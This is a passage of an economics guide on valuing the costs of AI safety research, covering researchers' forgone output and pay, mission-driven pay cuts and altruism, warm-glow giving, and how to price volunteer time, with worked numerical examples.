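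When the alternative job is making AI systems more capable, people disagree even about whether the spillover is good or bad. Faster progress gives users better tools sooner, often for much less than the tools are worth to them. It also leaves less time to find out how the systems fail before companies release them, and the people a failure would hurt have no say in what the laboratory pays its staff. Someone who thinks a year of capability research is worth $400,000 to the employer but does $500,000 of expected harm to others would value it at minus $100,000 in total. On that view, hiring the researcher away benefits society even if she does nothing useful afterwards.

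Pay cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how dangerous the systems are. The effect of one researcher leaving is easier to bound. If the laboratory refills her post within weeks, it goes on producing most of the same good and harm, so her departure has a smaller spillover than the job itself, whether that spillover is good or bad.

### Pay that comes from bidding

The most sought-after people may be paid far more than they add to society's output. Sanders and Schneier write that in 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They also describe technology firms spending billions to hire start-ups' leading staff without buying the companies.

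Epoch AI explains much of this with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that several less able people can't replace one better person. Taylor Swift earned an estimated $60 to $70 million from Spotify in 2025 while other very popular singers earned $5 to $25 million, though few listeners would call her several times better. A plumber who is slightly better than her rivals can't earn a similar premium because she fixes one sink at a time.

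AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT had almost a billion users when Epoch AI published its analysis in May 2026, and a handful of models served them all. Compute is also scarce, so hiring more people can't easily replace good judgement about which experiments to run.

High pay of this kind can still reflect real output. An improvement worth two cents a year to each of a billion users is worth $20 million a year, and a company that pays the person responsible $10 million isn't overpaying. The superstar effect explains how a researcher can earn a hundred times as much as a postdoc without being a hundred times better, but it doesn't show that society would lose little if she left.

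Companies sometimes bid for a researcher to gain an advantage over a rival, and their offers can then far exceed what she would add to output. Suppose two companies are competing for a contract worth $50 million in profit. A researcher who joins either one raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and cuts its rival's to 40 percent. Each company is therefore 20 percentage points more likely to win if she joins it than if she joins its rival. That difference is worth $10 million, so both will bid up to that amount. If she turns them down for a nonprofit, one of them still earns the $50 million, and society loses only the improvement she would have made to the customer's product, say $400,000.

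Epoch AI thinks that the race between AI laboratories could in principle push pay well beyond what is socially valuable. It compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly sooner, with almost no benefit to anyone else. Epoch AI also notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A rival that hires such a person is partly paying for knowledge that already exists, though it avoids repeating the experiments.

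Sanders and Schneier go further and argue that firms are wrong to bet on individuals at all. They cite a large study of scientific papers published between 1900 and 2011, in which bigger collaborations had more impact even with self-citations excluded. This is good evidence that important research takes a team, but we can learn little from it about how much a team loses when its best member leaves.

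No one has a reliable way to separate the part of a researcher's pay that reflects output from the part that reflects positional bidding. Epoch AI knows of no good measure of researcher quality, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and extensive coordination. An analyst can only try several values for the positional share and see whether the conclusion changes. That share is probably largest for the few people with offers in the tens of millions. A researcher with a $400,000 offer would earn far less than even those people's ordinary colleagues at leading laboratories, who earn around $1 million.

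### When more money buys the same researchers

If few people can do a job, extra funding may raise their pay without adding much research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this in American survey data on scientists' pay. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists responds only weakly to pay, so much of each increase in government funding went to higher wages. The effect was strongest in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money, so public funding crowded out some private research.

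The split between pay and effort depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which research hours increase when pay rises by 1 percent. If total spending on researchers rises by s percent, then approximately

rise in pay = s ÷ (1 + e)

rise in hours = s × e ÷ (1 + e)

With an elasticity of 0.25, a 10 percent increase in spending raises pay by 8 percent and hours by only 2 percent.

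A large programme's budget is therefore a poor measure of its social cost. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $400,000, and a new programme hires 100 of them away from their employers, which pushes everybody's pay up to $440,000. The employers who lost staff gave up work worth at least $400,000 per person to them, but less than $440,000, or they would have matched the offer. At an average of $420,000, the social cost is $42 million, while the programme's payroll is $44 million. The other 900 researchers receive $36 million more from their own employers, which is a transfer. Adding the payroll and these raises would give $80 million, almost double the social cost.

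Later work partly supports Goolsbee. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them, and that the organisation of higher education limited the universities' response. *The Elasticity of Science*, a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, found that it takes a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly away from her current topic. According to the same study, grants for specified topics may still be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

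But Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research money raises productivity outside defence, which it would not do if it only raised salaries. Because they compare productivity with the money spent, their estimated return is already reduced by any money that went to higher pay. Their result for defence research is unclear, which fits Goolsbee's finding that defence-related scientists gained most in pay, though secrecy could also explain it.

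The supply of experienced people in AI safety seems to respond slowly to higher pay, judging by METR's trouble hiring despite its funds and salaries. A big increase in grants would therefore probably raise pay more than it increases the amount of research over the first year or two. Over a decade, as students choose the field, more of the money should fund additional research. A project that hires four people is too small to move the market, so its analyst can assume it won't affect pay.

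### When the alternative is another safety project

In a small field, a researcher's next-best job may well be at another safety team. Salary then doesn't measure the value of the research given up, because two nonprofits that don't sell their results can pay the same salary for research of very different value.

Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *How Good Is NLP?*, offer a formula for this kind of choice. They wrote it for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, who want to pick the topic that does the most good. For a researcher r and a topic t, they define the marginal impact as

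ΔI(t; r) = I(prog(t) + Δt(r)) − I(prog(t))

Here prog(t) is the progress that the field has already made on the topic, Δt(r) is the progress that this researcher would add with one unit of time or money, and I is the resulting benefit to society. A topic that many able people already work on may have a large total benefit and a small marginal impact. If t* is the topic with the largest marginal impact among those the researcher could pursue, the opportunity cost of working on t is

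Cost(t; r) = ΔI(t*; r) − ΔI(t; r)

If a researcher could spend a year on one of three topics, this measures how far the chosen topic falls short of the best of the three. Opportunity cost usually means the full value of the best alternative to the chosen topic.

| Topic | Value of the year's work | Shortfall from the best topic | Usual opportunity cost | Value minus usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
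| Detecting deception | $1,000,000 | $0 | $700,000 | +$300,000 |
| Filtering training data | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | −$300,000 |
| Making chatbots more polite | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | −$600,000 |

Both methods rank the topics in the same order, but mixing them can mislead. If an analyst subtracts the shortfall from the value of the work on training data, the result is a gain of $400,000, and the topic looks worth choosing even though a better one is available. The subtraction is a mistake because the shortfall is already a net figure.

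Jin and colleagues say the terms in their formulas can't be calculated directly, and they advise against using the framework for high-stakes decisions yet. A funder can still use it as a reminder to account for the work a researcher gives up to join a project. If a new project draws a researcher from a safety team where her work was worth $600,000 to one where it is worth $700,000, the project has added $100,000 of safety research.

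### The example project's researchers

The example project employs four researchers for a year, and each could earn $400,000 elsewhere. Their forgone output is 4 × $400,000, or $1.6 million, if they would have taken those jobs, if the $400,000 includes everything the other employers would have spent on them, and if work of that value goes undone somewhere as people change jobs to replace them.

That figure already includes the $600,000 payroll and the $1 million in pay the researchers forgo, perhaps partly because they like the work. Adding either sum to it would be double counting.

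| What the outside jobs would have produced | Per researcher | Four researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Output equal to pay | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Output equal to pay, plus spillovers worth half the pay | $600,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Output equal to half the pay, because the rest reflects bidding for position | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The assumption that spillovers are worth half the pay is modest compared with the estimates for R&D in general, but reasonable if the other employers would have kept most results secret. The assumption in the last row is harsh for people at this level of pay, because the most extreme bidding is for a few stars. Both corrections could apply at once. If each outside job produced $200,000 for the employer and another $200,000 for everyone else, the total would again be $1.6 million, so that figure is a sensible middle estimate.

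## Pricing pay cuts accepted for a mission

The $400,000 of forgone output already includes the $250,000 a year in pay that each researcher on the example project gives up. But she may get something in return that isn't recorded in payroll data, such as a job she enjoys more. In that case, society's net loss is less than $400,000, by an amount that depends on why she accepts the lower pay.

### The same pay cut for two different reasons

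Nadia leaves a $400,000 job at a technology firm for a $150,000 post at a safety nonprofit because she prefers picking her own problems and not spending weekends on product launches. She would not have come for less than $150,000, so she values the better working life at $250,000 a year. The firm and its customers lose work worth $400,000 and Nadia gains enjoyment worth $250,000, so the cost to society is $150,000, which is also her reservation wage for the post. If she would have come for as little as $120,000, the enjoyment is worth $280,000 and the social cost is $120,000. Someone who takes a pay cut purely because she likes the job therefore costs society no more than the nonprofit pays her.

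Omar makes the same move for the same pay, but he likes the new job exactly as much as the old one. He accepts the cut because he expects the research to protect other people. He gains no extra enjoyment to offset the lost work, so his year costs society the full $400,000.

Suppose the research is worth $500,000 to the people it protects.

| Party | If Nadia takes the post | If Omar takes the post |
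|---|---|---|
| The researcher | $0 ($250,000 less pay, $250,000 of enjoyment) | −$250,000 |
| Donors who fund the post | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| The old firm and its customers | $0 ($400,000 of work lost, $400,000 of pay saved) | $0 |
| People the research protects | +$500,000 | +$500,000 |
| Total | +$350,000 | +$100,000 |

Omar is glad that other people are safer, and he gave up $250,000 to make it happen. Adding that $250,000 to his side of the table would be double counting, because his gladness is about the protection those people get, and the table already includes all of that protection. The error can reverse a decision. If the research were worth only $300,000, Omar's move would leave society $100,000 worse off, but the extra $250,000 would make it look like a gain of $150,000.

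### Why concern for other people drops out

The same problem comes up whenever people care about one another. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together on separate budgets and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 a month for a study, and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. These sums total $300, more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Alice loses $25, and Bob's $25 loss makes her feel worse still.

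The $300 includes each person's pleasure in the other's room but leaves out their regret about the other's rent. Omar's $250,000 likewise includes his concern for the people he protects but leaves out the cost to the donors who pay his salary. If the research is worth $300,000 and costs the donors $150,000, other people gain a net $150,000. If Omar cared about the donors as much as about everyone else, and cared about no other person more than himself, he would not give up $250,000 for that gain.

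Bergstrom's rule is to add up only what people would pay for their own benefit. He first argued for it in a 1982 paper on small risks to life, *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* The rule assumes that people who care about others respect those others' own preferences. If so, any project that costs less than the total could leave everybody better off if they divided the cost suitably.

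A project can also fail the test even though everyone prefers it, because some people will accept a loss so that others can gain. Bergstrom shows that, under fairly weak conditions, this exception disappears once people have made all the gifts of money to each other that would please both sides. If their private values for a little more of a public good then add up to less than its cost, no increase in that good can benefit everyone.

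Some economists reject the rule. Bergstrom reports Michael Hanemann's objection that concern for others is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. That is true, but the calculation for Alice and Bob is wrong even if we fully respect their concern for each other, because it counts only half of that concern.

A stronger objection is that people may care about others' safety but not about whether those others would rather keep their money. The economist Michael Jones-Lee showed that the right value then lies between the sum of private values and the larger sum that includes all concern for others. Long explains in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* that ordinary benefit-cost analysis undervalues lives if people care mostly about others' safety, and overvalues them if people care mostly about others' wealth. The difference could be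 large. In a survey that Bergstrom describes, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

If people would pay to protect strangers from an AI disaster, regardless of what the strangers themselves would pay, some of that amount should count toward the value of safety research. But Omar's concern for those strangers doesn't lower the cost of his year, because he would care about them just as much if somebody else did the research.

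### The satisfaction of being the one who helps

Other people do care who does the helping. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a "warm glow" as reasons to give besides altruism. A warm glow is the satisfaction donors get from giving, apart from anything the gift achieves.

Suppose a woman gives $100 a year to an animal shelter, and the government taxes her an extra $100 and passes it to the shelter. If she only wanted the shelter to have the money, she would stop giving, leaving her and the shelter with as much money as before. Andreoni assumes that people care whether a gift is their own or the government's, and concludes that she will cut her donation by less than $100. This fits donors' behavior better than pure altruism does.

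A third researcher, Petra, might take the $150,000 post because she wants to do the work herself. Omar would be content for an equally good person to do it, and would then keep his old salary. Like Nadia's enjoyment, Petra's satisfaction benefits nobody else, so it isn't part of the $500,000 that the public gains.

Whether to count it is a matter of dispute. Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, considers a government that replaces some of its own spending with private donations and leaves the total unchanged. He asks whether society is better off merely because the donors now feel a warm glow. The case for saying yes is that these feelings are real preferences, which explain how people behave, and that a measure of welfare should respect people's preferences. Diamond thinks that the case against is better, for several reasons:

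- People get a similar glow from voting or campaigning for public spending, and an analyst who counts only the donors' glow will favor donations for no good reason.
- The feeling depends on how people see their gift. Someone who thinks she has been generous may feel quite differently if she decides that the charity took advantage of her.
- Some of it is relief from pressure to give, and removing the pressure would bring the same relief.
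- A glow presumably comes from other people's benefit, so counting both may be double counting. Diamond takes this argument from Peter Hammond's work on altruism.
- If warm glow counts, governments should spend resources on producing it, which doesn't seem to him a good use of them.

These arguments also apply fairly well to pay. Petra might be proud to work for $150,000 and then learn that the nonprofit had $10 million in the bank and could easily have paid her more. The double-counting argument is the weakest of the five, because Petra's pride is an extra feeling that only she has, whatever prompted it. The argument about how people see their gift is stronger, because it would be odd to treat a project as cheaper when its staff wrongly believe that it works.

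The safest course is to leave warm glow out of the main estimate and show how much including it would change the result. Suppose Petra attributes $100,000 of her pay cut to pleasanter work, $50,000 to pride in her own part (the warm glow) and $100,000 to concern for the people she helps. A year of her work then costs society $300,000, or $250,000 if the warm glow is counted.

### How motivation lowers pay

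Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, show how an employer can pay less to workers who care about its mission. In their model a project either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success equals the worker's effort, a number between 0 and 1. Effort costs her half its square. She receives a bonus b if the project succeeds, and success is also worth θ to her for its own sake. She then chooses

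effort = b + θ

so a dollar of motivation does the same job as a dollar of bonus. When she has a good job offer elsewhere, the bonus that will just attract her is

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

where u is the value to her of the other job, after allowing for the effort it takes, and w is a fixed wage that she gets whatever happens.

Suppose w is zero and u is 0.18, in units of $1 million. A worker who cares only about money needs a bonus of $600,000 for success. She has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, so her expected pay is $360,000. Her effort costs her $180,000. If she also values success for its own sake at $200,000, she needs a bonus of only $400,000 to work just as hard. She then expects $240,000 in pay and $120,000 in satisfaction, so her expected pay falls by exactly the satisfaction she expects from the mission.

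Besley and Ghatak add θ to the employer's gain to get the total gain to employer and worker. That total is correct for the two of them, but if the analyst also counts the benefit to the public, θ should be included only as far as it reflects a taste for the work. The model doesn't distinguish Nadia's reasons from Omar's, because both accept lower pay and work equally hard.

The model also takes motivation as fixed. Besley and Ghatak acknowledge that other economists think financial incentives can change how much people care about the work itself. If a market salary would make a researcher feel less committed, we can't infer from her pay cut what the mission would be worth to her at any other salary.

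### How much people give up

Scott Stern's 2004 study of postdoctoral biologists, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared several job offers made to the same person. Firms that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered less money. The pattern depended on this comparison, because these firms may also recruit more able scientists, who would get higher offers anywhere. Sanders and Schneier's discount of roughly 20 percent for jobs that allow publishing reflects the same kind of trade-off. This discount is mostly evidence of Nadia's motive, but part of it may be an investment in her career, since publications help a scientist get a better-paid job later.

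Studies of nonprofits address the question more directly, but their estimates of the pay gap differ. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics article, reports that nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13 percent more per hour than for-profit workers. Nonprofit workers are better educated on average, and after adjusting for workers' characteristics, the article finds that they earned 4 to 7 percent less. It also describes studies that follow people who switch sectors, which generally find very small pay differences. A study of Florida found a larger pay loss at churches and civic groups than at nonprofit banks and insurers.

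*Employees in the US Nonprofit Sector* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses tax records for nearly every American worker and finds that nonprofit workers earn 12 percent less, a gap that has been shrinking. Its model separates the part of pay a worker would earn anywhere from the part that depends on the employer, and attributes most of the gap to employers.

A 12 percent cut to a $400,000 salary is only $48,000. The example project's researchers give up 62.5 percent, so average pay cuts for nurses and teachers provide little evidence about them. The gap between nonprofit and for-profit pay can also understate people's willingness to give up pay. Nonprofit managers can't keep the profits, so they have less reason to hold wages down, which raises nonprofit pay and narrows the gap.

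Working conditions can be worth far more than these gaps. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2018) covers conditions such as hours, pace, telecommuting, paid time off and opportunities to serve one's community. Mullen said in the University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise* that people would trade about half their wage to go from the worst job on these measures to the best. Half of $400,000 is $200,000, so even if the researchers' outside jobs were the worst on every measure and their safety jobs the best, these conditions would explain only about 80 percent of the $250,000 cut. Jobs at technology firms are rarely that bad, though researchers with high incomes may value pleasant work more than the average person does. The measures also include the opportunity to serve a community, which is partly Omar's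 motive.

The clearest evidence for that motive comes from nonprofit chief executives. The NonProfit Times reports that, in a study of 119,167 nonprofits, chief executives' salaries fell by an average of 2.6 percent in states that raised the minimum wage, compared with nonprofits elsewhere. The cuts were larger at organizations with fewer financial resources, and the researchers found no such effect in for-profit companies. A higher minimum wage doesn't make a chief executive's job more pleasant, so enjoyment can't easily explain the cuts. The executives may have given up pay to protect their organizations' work, though boards may have imposed some of the cuts.

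In AI safety, the size of the cut varies a great deal with the employer. A METR advert reposted in March 2026 listed a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, close to what OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher. An older METR advert listed $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists. The two jobs may not be equivalent, but a rise fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which mission-driven employers have to pay more when other firms do. Base salaries also leave out company shares. Epoch AI reports that ordinary researchers at leading laboratories earn roughly $1 million a year, so a METR researcher on $350,000 who could get such a job gives up about $650,000 a year.

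Government pays less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, offered £85,000 to £95,000 at one grade in 2026. Of that, £42,495 was base salary and the rest was an allowance for technical talent. Officials apparently did not expect the mission alone to attract enough researchers at the base rate. The institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert gave a range of £65,000 to £145,000 across grades. Comparing these figures with San Francisco salaries exaggerates the pay cut for someone who would never have left London.

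### Whether a pay cut is a donation

Some people in AI safety argue that a researcher who gives up $250,000 in pay does about as much good as someone who donates $250,000. The two have the same effect on the nonprofit's budget. If the nonprofit paid Omar $400,000 instead of $150,000 and he gave back the extra $250,000, both would have as much money as they do now, apart from taxes.

Suppose Omar keeps his old job and donates $250,000 a year instead of taking the pay cut. The nonprofit adds the $150,000 it would have paid him and hires Pia, whose work elsewhere was also worth $400,000. Either way, Omar has $150,000 to live on, and one of them does safety research while the other does commercial work. If Omar and Pia are equally good at both jobs, the donation and the pay cut have the same effect.

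The comparison fails if the nonprofit can't find anyone like Pia, because Omar then does more good by taking the job. METR's trouble hiring suggests that this happens. The comparison fails in the opposite direction if dozens of people nearly as good as Omar would also work for $150,000. The nonprofit would then never have paid $400,000, so his pay cut saves it almost nothing. Besley and Ghatak also point out that donors can't be sure how an organization will spend their money, which is a reason to join it instead of donating.

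When a safety researcher at a company asks for $100,000 less than it would have paid, that money may be a gift to the company's owners. Its profits rise by $100,000 unless it spends the savings on more safety work.

### When many people want the job

A nonprofit with many willing applicants can pay far less than the work is worth. Suppose it has ten posts, each producing research worth $500,000 a year. If thirty qualified people would work for $150,000 out of concern for the results, the nonprofit can fill all ten posts at that wage.

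Now suppose that only eight people would do so. The nonprofit has to offer more to fill the last two posts, say $400,000, and if it pays equal salaries for equal work, the other eight get $400,000 too. They care about the mission just as much, but their pay no longer reflects it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article makes the same point about nonprofits in general, where pay falls only if the last people hired would also accept less. A high salary is therefore weak evidence that the staff took the job for the money.

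Low pay can also lead a nonprofit to create posts that aren't worth their cost. Suppose it hires an eleventh researcher for $150,000 to write reports worth $200,000. Because she accepted a pay cut, the nonprofit comes out $50,000 ahead on its own accounts. But society loses $200,000 if the work she gave up was worth $400,000 and she takes no special pleasure in writing the reports.

### A test for telling the reasons apart

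An analyst can ask the researcher whether she would take the same pay cut for an equally pleasant job that had no effect on anyone else. The imagined job should have the same colleagues, hours, freedom and career prospects, but nobody would ever use the results. She might, for example, work on equally interesting puzzles for a game that never goes on sale.

A year of her work costs society the lowest salary at which she would leave the $400,000 job for the imagined one. If that salary is $300,000, pleasanter work is worth $100,000 to her, and concern for others accounts for the other $150,000 of her pay cut. The $300,000 cost is her old salary minus the $100,000 she gains from pleasanter work. Nadia's figure would be $150,000 and Omar's $400,000. Someone who finds safety work grim, perhaps because she has to read violent or abusive material, might require $450,000, so her year would cost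 society more than her old salary.

The answers are rough because people are poor judges of what they would do in situations they have never faced, and those who have made a sacrifice may prefer to think of it as generous. Some researchers would also stop enjoying the puzzles if the work didn't matter. For them, an analyst can give a range from their answer to this question to the lowest pay they would accept for the real job.

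A second question is whether someone would still want the post if an equally good candidate would otherwise fill it. Omar would say no, since the public would get the same protection without him. Petra would say yes, which indicates warm glow.

Surveys rarely separate these reasons. Bergstrom describes researchers who went back to people willing to contribute to wildlife protection and asked them why. About 40 percent wanted to do their fair share. Others liked knowing the animals would survive, and others were pleased to have contributed to a good cause. A pay cut combines the same kinds of reasons in one figure.

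### The example project's pay cuts

Let e be the share of the pay cut that enjoyment of the work explains. If work in the outside jobs is worth what it pays, the four researchers cost society

4 × ($400,000 − e × $250,000)

| e | Social cost per researcher | Four researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (they work only for the results) | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 0.5 | $275,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 1 (they work only because they like it) | $150,000 | $600,000 |

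The $600,000 payroll is the right figure only in the last case, and that case is hard to believe for a pay cut this large. If the researchers value their freedom as highly as scientists seem to value publishing, at about 20 percent of the outside salary, e is 0.32 and the cost is $1.28 million. If e is 0.8, which is about the most that Mullen's estimate allows, the cost is $800,000. Until somebody asks the four researchers, 0.5 is a reasonable middle value.

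The saving from enjoyment depends on the researchers' pay, not on whether their outside work is worth more or less than its salary. If spillovers raise the value of that work to $600,000 per researcher, the total at e = 0.5 is $2.4 million − $500,000, or $1.9 million. If the work is worth only $200,000 per researcher, the total is $800,000 − $500,000, or $300,000, which is half the payroll.

In the net welfare formula, enjoyment is part of G, the workers' gains. An analyst can therefore either set C at $1.6 million and G at $500,000, or use a net cost of $1.1 million for the researchers and leave their enjoyment out of G.

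## Pricing unpaid work

The example project's volunteers are unpaid, so an analyst has no salary to use in pricing their 2,000 hours. The analyst needs to estimate both the cost, which is what people lose because the hours go to the project, and the benefit, which is what the work is worth to those who use it. These two figures can differ greatly.

Suppose a retired plumber spends a Saturday repairing the boiler in a village hall instead of going fishing, which he values at $60. Another plumber would have charged $400, so the hall saves $400 and the repair costs society $60. If he were still working and turned down a $400 job at somebody's house to do the repair, the hall would still save $400, but the repair would also cost society $400, because the household would go without hot water.

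### What the time costs

If a volunteer gives up hours of paid work, the cost is their pay before tax, plus any employer's contributions, as it is for paid researchers. When a freelance programmer gives up an eight-hour day at $70 an hour, society loses about $560 worth of work, even if she would have kept only $376 after tax.

Most volunteers give up free time rather than paid work, and free time has no market price. In theory, someone who can choose her own hours works until another hour of leisure is worth as much to her as another hour's pay. But many jobs have fixed hours, and some people have no job, so a wage may not measure what their free time is worth to them.

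In *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, Mas and Pallais (2019) measured the value of free time with real job offers. In 2017 they advertised temporary phone-survey and data-entry jobs in 80 large American metropolitan areas and asked each applicant to choose between two versions that differed only in hours and pay. Applicants who were hired got the version they had chosen. One applicant might choose between 25 hours a week at $18 an hour and 30 hours at $15. Both versions pay $450 a week, so anyone who picks the longer one works five more hours for no extra pay. Mas and Pallais randomly varied the extra pay for the last five hours to find the point at which applicants became willing to work them.

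They concentrated on unemployed applicants, whose likely wage they predicted at $13.93 an hour from their age, education and other characteristics.

| Extra hours offered, per week | Value of an hour of free time | Share of the predicted wage |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 | $4.80 | 34% |
| From 20 to 25 | $8.95 | 64% |
| From 35 to 40 | $12.00 | 86% |
| From 40 to 45 | $21.89 | 157% |

Averaged over a full 40-hour week, free time was worth 58 percent of the predicted wage. When Mas and Pallais put similar choices to hourly workers in a nationally representative survey, they got 61 percent. *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, a study of farming households in western Kenya, also suggests 60 percent of the market wage as a rule of thumb, though it found that households made inconsistent choices, partly because people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it.

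The 60 percent rule suits a full-time volunteer who would otherwise have no job. It is too high for a student with plenty of spare time who gives up five hours a week, and too low for an employee who volunteers on top of a 40-hour week. The figure for hours beyond 40 is the least certain. US overtime law prevented Mas and Pallais from offering less than $27 an hour for them, and most applicants accepted that wage, so the average value of those hours is partly extrapolated. The applicants were mostly women looking for phone-survey work, and nobody knows whether machine learning engineers value their evenings in the same proportion to their pay.

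### When the time costs nothing

Analysts sometimes set the cost of volunteers' time at zero because the volunteers would choose the activity anyway. This reason can mean two things, and each affects the benefit differently.

Suppose that every weekend Ines writes software for finding errors in AI models, and that she would write the same software whether or not a nonprofit put its name on it. The nonprofit's project has no opportunity cost for her, but her software isn't a benefit of the project either, because it would exist without the project.

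Jonas would otherwise have spent his weekends playing chess, and he enjoys the project's puzzles exactly as much. His enjoyment of the puzzles offsets the chess he gives up, so the net cost of his time is zero and everything he produces counts as a gain from the project. In the net welfare formula, his lost chess belongs in C, the value of the inputs elsewhere, and his enjoyment of the puzzles belongs in G, the workers' gains.

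A volunteer isn't necessarily like Jonas. She may find the work dull and do it for other people's sake, and her concern for them cannot reduce the cost, for the same reason that it could not when researchers accepted lower pay. As with a pay cut, the analyst can ask whether she would spend the hours on the task if nobody ever used the result.

### What the work is worth

Replacement cost is what an organisation would have to pay staff to do its volunteers' work. The largest recent British estimate comes from *Estimating the economic and social value of volunteering* (Cannings, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK's Department for Culture, Media and Sport. It covers the 12.27 million adults in England who gave unpaid help to a group or club at least once in 2021/22.

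They matched 13 kinds of volunteering to occupations and took the median hourly wage for each. Leading a group, sitting on a committee or campaigning counts as professional work at £21.83 an hour. Raising money or helping to run an event counts as clerical work at £12.04. Driving people, visiting them, befriending them or giving them advice counts as personal service at £10.39. They averaged the rates for volunteers who did several kinds of work, because the survey didn't ask how long people spent on each. The 1,244.9 million hours volunteered, at an average of £13.20, come to £16.43 billion. Weekly volunteers, about 30 percent of all volunteers, accounted for 63 percent of the total.

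Because the method relies on wages, any oddities in wages carry over to its estimates. For example, it values an hour spent campaigning for a hospice more than twice as highly as an hour spent sitting with its patients.

It also assumes that one volunteer hour does as much as one paid hour. Charities and other practitioners told Cannings and colleagues that this was unrealistic, and they agree in the study's annex. A volunteer who comes in once a month may be slower than an employee because he has forgotten where things are. A volunteer may also be better, like a retired judge who gives legal advice. The team considered asking organisations what share of their volunteers they would replace with staff, but decided that few could give a reliable answer. If a volunteer hour were worth 70 percent of a paid one, the total would fall to £11.5 billion.

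A second problem is that, even if volunteers work as well as staff, the organisation might not think the work worth paying for. Suppose a village museum opens on Sundays because volunteers run the desk. Staff would cost £120 a day, and the few visitors who come would pay at most £40 in total for the extra day. Without volunteers the museum would close on Sundays, so their work is worth £40. Staff wages can also understate the value of volunteers' work, because a food bank may have no money for staff although its work is worth far more than their wages.

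Cannings and colleagues left out employers' pension contributions and national insurance, arguing that these costs matter to an organisation that hires staff but do not affect the value of the activity. This choice is debatable, because the Green Book includes these costs in the value of a worker's time.

### The volunteers' own benefit

Cannings and colleagues added £8.26 billion to the replacement cost to account for improvements in the volunteers' own lives. They used Understanding Society, a survey that returns to the same British households every year and asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Volunteers tend to differ from other people in ways that also affect happiness, so the study compared each person's satisfaction in different years. People's satisfaction was 0.033 points higher in years when they volunteered.

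The Treasury values a one-point rise in life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Converting this to 2021 prices and to the shorter scale gives £20,634. Multiplying by 0.033 and by 12.27 million volunteers gives about £8.3 billion, or close to £673 per volunteer.

The estimate is imprecise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.012 to 0.053, which corresponds to about £3 billion to £13 billion. Comparing the same people at different times removes the influence of lasting traits such as generosity, but a change that makes someone happier and also frees up time, such as a better job, could still distort the result. *Rapid evidence assessment of valuation methods for civil society* (2025), a review of 56 studies, lists selection bias and problems with the scale among the weaknesses of this way of valuing wellbeing.

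People who volunteered at least once a month but less than once a week gained 0.061 points of satisfaction, while weekly volunteers gained 0.034. Weekly volunteers give about 205 hours a year and monthly ones about 86, so the gain is worth roughly £3.40 an hour for the weekly group and £15 for the monthly group. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if free time becomes more valuable as people give up more of it.

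### Why the British total is gross

The two parts add up to £24.69 billion, or £2,012 per volunteer. Cannings and colleagues had planned to subtract the costs and had worked out how to measure them. They listed four main kinds: pay that volunteers give up, expenses that nobody refunds, what organisations spend on recruiting and managing volunteers, and public funding. They left out all four because a partial estimate might mislead and a full one would have required a new survey. Charities rarely record their spending on volunteers separately, and the study's planners expected few to find time to answer questions about it.

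The £24.69 billion is a gross benefit, but subtracting the value of volunteers' 1.2 billion hours (£9.9 billion at 60 percent of the average replacement wage) would count most of their sacrifice twice. A volunteer's satisfaction with her year already reflects both her pleasure in the work and the evenings she didn't spend with her family. Cannings and colleagues likewise call the wellbeing figure a net effect that includes the costs to volunteers. If a volunteer's enjoyment of the work is worth £900 to her and the leisure she gives up is worth £600, the survey captures the £300 difference. Subtracting the £600 again would make her appear £300 worse off.

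The wellbeing figure leaves out what organisations spend and the tax that the government loses when volunteers do less paid work. If the comparison holds income constant, it also leaves out the effect of the volunteer's lower pay on her satisfaction. The figure may also include too much, since some of a volunteer's satisfaction comes from being glad that other people are better off, and the replacement cost already represents their benefit.

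Lost paid work is probably a small part of the average volunteer's opportunity cost. There is weak evidence that employed people who volunteered worked about eight minutes less a week the following year. That is under 7 hours a year, compared with the 101 hours the average volunteer gave. People aged 16 to 25 did slightly more paid work after volunteering, possibly because it helped them find jobs.

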